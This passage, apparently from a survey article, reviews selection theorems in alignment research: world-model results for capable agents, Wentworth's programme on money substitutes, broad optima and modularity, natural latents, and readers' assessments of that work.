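For a transition probability of 0.5, a goal depth of 101 (which allows 50 attempts) and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Greater depth shrinks this bound for any failure rate below 1, so even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if its guarantee extends to very long goals. But for a rare transition with probability 0.001, the bound at the same depth and failure rate is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that transition.

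The bound is useless at a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no better method exists for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so such an agent's choices are compatible with any value of a given transition probability. It has to pick the action most likely to produce the desired outcome, but it doesn't need to know how likely that outcome is.

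Richens and colleagues tried out a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors included these:

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
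|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The method still worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the training steps. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model the agent already has, but not that an agent designed without one acquires it. The errors level off at roughly the inaccuracy one would expect in the agent's own model after 10,000 steps, which allow only about 100 tries of each action in each state.

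The result differs from Savage's theorem, which attributes beliefs to an agent without testing them against the world. Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the environment's real probabilities because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds in that environment. If one assumes instead that the agent's choices are nearly optimal by its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes.

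### Average performance and hidden information

The experiment showed that a limit on the failure rate for every single goal is a demanding assumption. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaced it with low average regret over a specified family of tasks and allowed the agent to choose at random. Nayebi cites Wentworth's 2021 post for this style of argument and calls the results selection theorems.

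The proofs start from a single bet. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time. It wins with a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.8, so its regret is 7.5% of the best possible result. In general, if *w* is the probability of backing the wrong side and *m* is the distance between the event's probability and one half, the regret is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

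Low regret therefore means few wrong bets, except when the odds are nearly even and mistakes cost almost nothing.

This again gives estimates of the transition probabilities when applied to the either-or goals, but the guarantee is much weaker. With 50 attempts and an average regret of 0.1, the simplest form of Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below about 0.39.

An observer can also recover only some kinds of knowledge. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a lamp lights. In one version, pressing a switch has no effect, and in another it reverses the result. The lamp lights half the time in both versions, whether or not the agent presses the switch. But in the first version, a lamp that has just lit would also have lit if the agent had made the opposite choice, and in the second it would not have. An observer can't distinguish the two versions even from perfect performance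 on Nayebi's goals.

The larger advance concerns agents that don't see the whole state. Their tasks are bets on what they will observe after a given series of actions. An agent with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the odds are lopsided. These bets need not reveal its probabilities, because the right bet is the same whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To find the agent's probability for an event, the observer must let it choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning, much as the farmer's jobs had different thresholds.

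With *K* evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 if there is no regret, and at most 0.15 if the average regret is 0.01.

Agents with a limited view also need memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories has an average regret of at least 37.5% on this bet. Low regret therefore requires a memory that separates them, and Nayebi derives several corollaries from this:

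- **Modularity.** If the tasks fall into separate blocks, the memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but one tangled memory could preserve them all, so it doesn't imply that the agent has separate parts.
- **Tracking regimes.** If hidden conditions change which bet is right, the memory must keep track of those conditions. Nayebi compares the resulting variables to emotions, because they could influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about feelings.
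- **Convergence.** Two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tasks have equivalent memories, up to relabelling, if neither memory draws distinctions that the tasks don't require.

The condition in the convergence result serves the same purpose as the farmer's demand for a short note. Without the condition, two agents could share the necessary distinctions but differ in everything else they remember. Nayebi's results are all mathematical, and the paper reports no experiments.

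Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the work of Richens and colleagues to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to settle every either-or goal can achieve a failure rate of one half, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures.

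Cifuentes's result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is less surprising given that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can do no better than wander at random. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without any knowledge of the underlying world.

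Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, considered an agent that faces several environments without being told which one it is in. If the agent passes through the same state in two environments but needs a different action in each to succeed, its memory in that state must differ between them. They also proved that an observer can decode approximate transition probabilities from the memory if it contains enough information to estimate how well each action serves certain test goals. This assumption is strong because success at those goals depends on the next state, so estimating how well an action serves them already amounts to predicting what the action will do.

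### Recoverable information and internal structure

How much an agent must know depends on what it has to do. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of World Models in Optimal Reward Maximizers* (Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, 2026) studies agents that maximize a given reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ fixed rules that assign one action to each state. Learning which rule is optimal provides at most about 46 bits of information about the environment, far too little to specify its transition probabilities with any precision. The theorems that recover a full model get their information from the agent's responses to many different goals. Nayebi states the general limit that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

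Even when the tasks require an agent to carry the information, it need not have a separate component that serves as a model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Their test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts for each, a table of about 100,000 stored first moves, plus rules for reaching each state, would be enough for the goals in their proof. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from this table, even though the agent would never compute a prediction.

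A defender of world models can reply that such a table works only for the goals listed in it. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent of realistic size could store an answer for each. It would have to compute its answers, and a model is an efficient way to do that. This is a good reason to expect models in compact agents that can handle many goals, but it depends on a limit on the agent's size, which these theorems don't include.

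Many artificial-life systems perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs and updating them. On this view, the model depends partly on how the observer describes the agent.

Researchers who want to find a model inside a neural network therefore have to examine the network's internal activity. Because the policy depends on that activity, the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that the activity contains the model's information, but it doesn't show where that information is or what form it takes.

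## Which other gaps did Wentworth identify, and how far have they been closed?

The world-model theorems take an agent's goals as given. The betting theorems derive goals, but only for agents that deal in money or something like it, and bacteria, for example, don't use money. Wentworth wanted a replacement for money and a better account of what goals are about. Most of all, he wanted theorems about the internal structure of agents.

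### A substitute for money

In the comments on his post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), Wentworth explained why coherence theorems need a resource that is limited and has many uses. If an agent could have reached the same state using less of that resource, it made a mistake whatever its goals are, so an observer can recognize the mistake without knowing those goals.

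The candidate in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* was power, which Alex Turner had defined as, roughly, an agent's average ability to achieve a range of possible goals. Suppose a robot must choose between a left corridor that leads to one room and a right corridor that leads to three, and has to stay in whichever room it enters. Four different values can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. The best room is on the right in 18 of them, so going right, which keeps more options open, is optimal for three quarters of these goals. Turner's theorems generalize this argument, and he later extended them to agents that aren't optimal, such as those that settle for any good enough outcome.

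*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that resources, information and staying alive all add to an agent's power to achieve its goals. Power therefore looks something like a currency, but no theorem seems to have turned it into one. Unlike money, power may not put everything on a single scale. Whether a library key or a workshop key gives someone more power depends on whether they want to read or build.

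Optimal agents also give up options for good reasons. One of Turner's readers described a car on a one-way street with four stopping places, each equally likely to be the best. The car should drive past the first one three times out of four, even though it can never go back. An observer who counted lost options as waste would wrongly conclude that the car was badly designed. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems even when they are used for their original purpose, as evidence that AI systems are likely to seek power.

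Wentworth had another candidate, negentropy, the physicist's measure of how far a system is from complete disorder. In a related discussion, a reader imagined putting ten heavy rocks into a wall of cubby-holes. Filling the top row takes more work than filling the bottom row, though the two goals are equally specific. Wentworth replied that the extra work matters only because the energy could have served some other goal. This remained a suggestion. His 2024 theorem about final states needs no resource, but it covers only deterministic worlds.

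### What goals are about

In a coherence theorem, the agent's utility function applies to the outcomes of bets, whereas people's goals apply to variables in their models of the world. In *The Plan* (2023), one of his yearly accounts of his research, Wentworth gives the example of wanting a tree he planted to be healthy, not merely wanting to think it is. The tree is such a variable, and there may be no way to settle a bet on it. In his third post of 2021, he complained that economists and AI researchers cite the coherence theorems and then use utility functions over whole states of the world, which the theorems don't justify.

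Wentworth thought the description-length result had a more suitable kind of input. It starts from the fact that a code is shorter on average when common outcomes have short symbols, as common letters do in Morse code. In an ideal code, an outcome with probability *p* takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If three outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for an agent, raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 4, 2 and 1. Dividing these by their total gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which add up to 1.

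| Outcome | Utility | Probability in the model | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |
| Middle | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| Worst | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |

The code length of an outcome *x* is therefore

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)} = \log_2 7 - u(x),$$

so each unit of utility saves exactly one bit. A gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst has an expected utility of 1.2 and an expected code length of 1.61 bits. The middle outcome for certain has a utility of 1 and takes 1.81 bits. An agent that maximizes expected utility and one that minimizes expected code length both choose the gamble, and they agree about every other choice too. The code has to stay fixed. The agent isn't looking for a better code; it is changing the world so that this code describes it briefly.

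The expected code length is also the sum of the entropy of what actually happens and the mismatch between the actual probabilities and the model's. If an agent always gets the best outcome, the entropy is zero and the mismatch is 0.81 bits. An agent that reproduces the model's probabilities does worse, because the mismatch is zero but the entropy is 1.38 bits. Wentworth showed that one can rewrite any such problem so that the entropy is the same whatever the agent does. The agent's task is then to make the world match the model as closely as possible. He guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already had this idea, and a reader later matched the formula to a term in Friston's theory of how organisms act.

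In the survey, Wentworth called this a "very weak" selection theorem. Every utility function has a matching code, so the result rules nothing out. It doesn't mention an agent, and it gives no reason to think selection would produce one. Wentworth also told a reader that counting bits, unlike utilities alone, shows whether a change is large or small. That is doubtful, because doubling all the utilities leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but increases the gap between the best and worst outcomes from two bits to four.

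The equivalence allows a goal to be about a tree, but it doesn't explain how a variable in someone's head comes to refer to a real tree. Wentworth conjectured that evolved agents tend to have goals about natural abstractions, high-level summaries of the world that many different minds would arrive at. He still treated the problem as open in 2023.

### Broad and robust optima

Wentworth's third post proposed a different way to study internal structure, based on the kinds of optima that selection finds. Most existing theorems describe the best designs, but selection finds broad optima, which stay good when their parameters or genes change a little, because it can't reach an excellent design whose neighbours all fail. It also favours robust optima, which stay good when the environment changes a little, because it tests designs only on samples of the environment.

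Wentworth connected robustness with agency. Choices fixed in training have to suit every environment the system might meet. If the best choice varies between environments and the system can work it out from what it observes, it is better to let the system choose. The farmer's note in the Gooder Regulator Theorem serves a similar purpose, but Wentworth wanted a proof that included the selection process and didn't need an artificial bottleneck.

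Breadth was supposed to explain modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact through few variables. Suppose 100 genes shape an organ that affects the rest of the body through only three quantities. Many combinations of small genetic changes will leave those three quantities unchanged, so the design tolerates a lot of mutation. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that body plans seem to have evolved for nearly the opposite reason, so that a small mutation can make a large, useful change, such as adding a segment.

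Wentworth called his arguments "hand-wavy", and also offered some calculus. Suppose moving two parameters *x* and *y* away from their best values costs

$$\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2 + cxy,$$

where *c* is the strength of their interaction. The usual measure of curvature, the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, is $1 - c^2$. This is largest when *c* is zero, and Wentworth concluded that the optimum is broadest when the parts don't interact.

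But a large determinant means a sharp peak, so the argument as he stated it supports the opposite conclusion. The area in which the cost stays below a given level is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the interaction between the two parameters. An interaction of 0.8 makes this area 67% larger, because a change in one parameter can partly cancel a change in the other. His conclusion holds if we instead fix how far each parameter can move when the other is free to compensate. The same interaction then makes the area 40% smaller. A theorem would have to establish which comparison matters to a real selection process.

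### The modularity project

*Selection Theorems: Modularity* (2022) is a series of five posts by Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq, who began the work at that year's AI Safety Camp with Wentworth as their mentor. They started by asking why organisms are highly modular when neural networks evolved with genetic algorithms are mostly non-modular. A leading explanation, which Kashtan and Alon tested in simulations in 2005, is that organisms face goals that vary in a modular way. For example, the temperature may change while the terrain stays the same, so a separate system for regulating heat is useful.

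The team had trouble defining modularity, both for changes of task and for networks. They counted a change of task as modular if networks that do well on the old and new tasks can be identical except in one part. A reader pointed out that if a task needs only 10% of a network's parameters, nearly any change of task would qualify, and the team agreed this was a problem. The standard measure of a network's modularity compares the number of connections within groups to the number expected by chance. But two strong connections can cancel each other out and carry no information, so the team wanted a measure based on information. One of their posts lists ten experiments for other people to run.

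Their clearest mathematical result concerned the breadth of the region around a good solution, which McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) analysed in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*. If a network adds up two internal signals that always rise and fall together, training can raise the weight on one and lower the weight on the other without changing the output, so the optimum is completely flat in that direction. Selection for broad optima therefore favours networks with fewer and smaller independent features. Such networks are simpler in that sense, but not necessarily modular.

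*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) came closer to the original aim. It proves that some of these flat directions are associated with sparse interactions between features, and uses this link to develop a way to search for modules. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do equally well. The theory's measure of breadth also predicts how well a model generalizes, which Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* gives as a reason to look for features this way. None of this is the comprehensive theorem the 2022 team hoped for, which would specify when selection produces modules.

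Breadth may also be the wrong property to study. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025) argued that it matters more whether training can reach a solution, because training explores only near its current position. If a solution has 1,000 pieces that are useless until all of them are in place, the expected search time is exponential in the number of pieces. If training can add the pieces in groups of at most 50, with each group helping a little, the time is exponential only in the group size.

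### Does behaving like an agent require being built like one?

Wentworth took this question from Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, and returned to it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He wanted a theorem showing that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who could state this precisely and prove it before Wentworth did, with the reward falling to zero over about a year. The theorem still has no general proof.

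The obvious counterexample is a table of stored responses, like the one that could satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Alfred Harwood examined this case in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) as part of Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, which later produced the paper on reward maximizers. Limiting the system's size would exclude such tables, but a small system could still be a collection of rules of thumb, with no model and no search.

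### The turn to abstraction

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth gave his approach to alignment a better than even chance of working in time. He planned to work on abstraction first and selection theorems second, and he expected "to ride that train most of the way to the destination". Abstraction came first because proving that a network contains a model of trees, for example, requires a general account of what counts as a tree and of which parts of the network to examine.

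Wentworth never really got to the second stage. *The Plan* (2022) reported that theory was ahead of schedule and practice a little behind. He had hoped for efficient algorithms to find abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of that year, but "that basically didn't happen". By 2023 he thought singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture for the selection-theorem side, and he left that side to the people working on it. He hoped the two lines of research would together produce a "grand theorem" showing how structures inside a selected system come to correspond to natural abstractions in its environment.

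His own main result was the natural latent, which he developed with David Lorell. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times and splits the results into two batches, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each batch is enough to estimate the coin's bias, Λ, to within about three percentage points. To someone who already knows the bias, one batch is no help in predicting the other. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately:

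$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx 0, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0, \qquad I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \approx 0.$$

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the bias, to a suitable precision, and *I* is the information that the batches still share.

Suppose another observer has a different summary that also makes the batches independent. If each batch determines the bias exactly, this summary must determine it too. Otherwise the bias could still vary given the summary, and the batches would vary together, so they would not be independent. Any two observers whose summaries account for everything the batches have in common can therefore both work out the bias. This is a good reason to expect different minds to share some concepts, but it assumes that they have such summaries, and a selection theorem would have to show why they do.

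Wentworth and Lorell then tried to put the theory into practice. According to *The Plan* (2024), they spent three or four months on an image editor meant to change natural latents inside an image-generating network. It didn't work well, and they learned so little from it that they considered the project a major mistake. Wentworth now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, mainly because he had given up hope that the wider field would soon settle on a shared approach. When a reader asked whether applying the theory was harder than he had expected, he called it "pretty on-par".

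In 2025 they shifted their focus again. *The Plan* (2025) describes natural latents as a foothold and says the next foothold is still to be found. One way forward is to look for laws governing how patterns in data get "burned in" to trained systems. With such laws, researchers could look inside a network and learn which abstractions its environment contains, without knowing them beforehand. This is close to the internal-structure question Wentworth posed in 2021, and he describes it as wide open.

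### How readers judged the programme

Several people later reviewed the programme post, and Vika and DragonGod were both enthusiastic. Vika considered the agenda one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine learning. DragonGod compared selection theorems to results about algorithms. For example, any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs at least about *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case, whatever machine it runs on. DragonGod hoped for safety guarantees that would likewise hold regardless of how developers build their systems.

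DragonGod thought "agent" was too narrow. A language model that has only learned to predict text is powerful but doesn't fit the traditional picture of an agent. DragonGod proposed theorems about anything an optimization process produces, and about how to infer the objective from the product. These would cover more systems, but they would give up the assumption of goal-directed behaviour, which most of the existing proofs need.

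Kwa's main lesson from the post was that any argument from coherence should come down to an argument about selection. But Kwa had seen little research on selection theorems in the couple of years since, and wondered whether the subject was too hard for the field at that stage. LessWrong's index of posts on selection theorems fits that impression, with eight posts from 2022, one from 2023 and two from 2024. Both of the 2024 posts explain Richens and Everitt's paper on causal models. The index leaves out the academic papers, so it understates the later activity.

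The abstraction work has had harsher critics. One commenter on the 2025 update recalled that Wentworth and Lorell had thought a year earlier that they needed to be three to four times as productive to be on track, and saw little sign of that. The commenter also accused them of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and of lumping together things as different as a particular object and a whole category. A second commenter doubted that there is a single formula for good concepts, any more than there is one for a strong economy, and guessed that 10,000 people had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts. The first commenter thought 10,000 was far too high, and ranked Wentworth third among philosophers of alignment.
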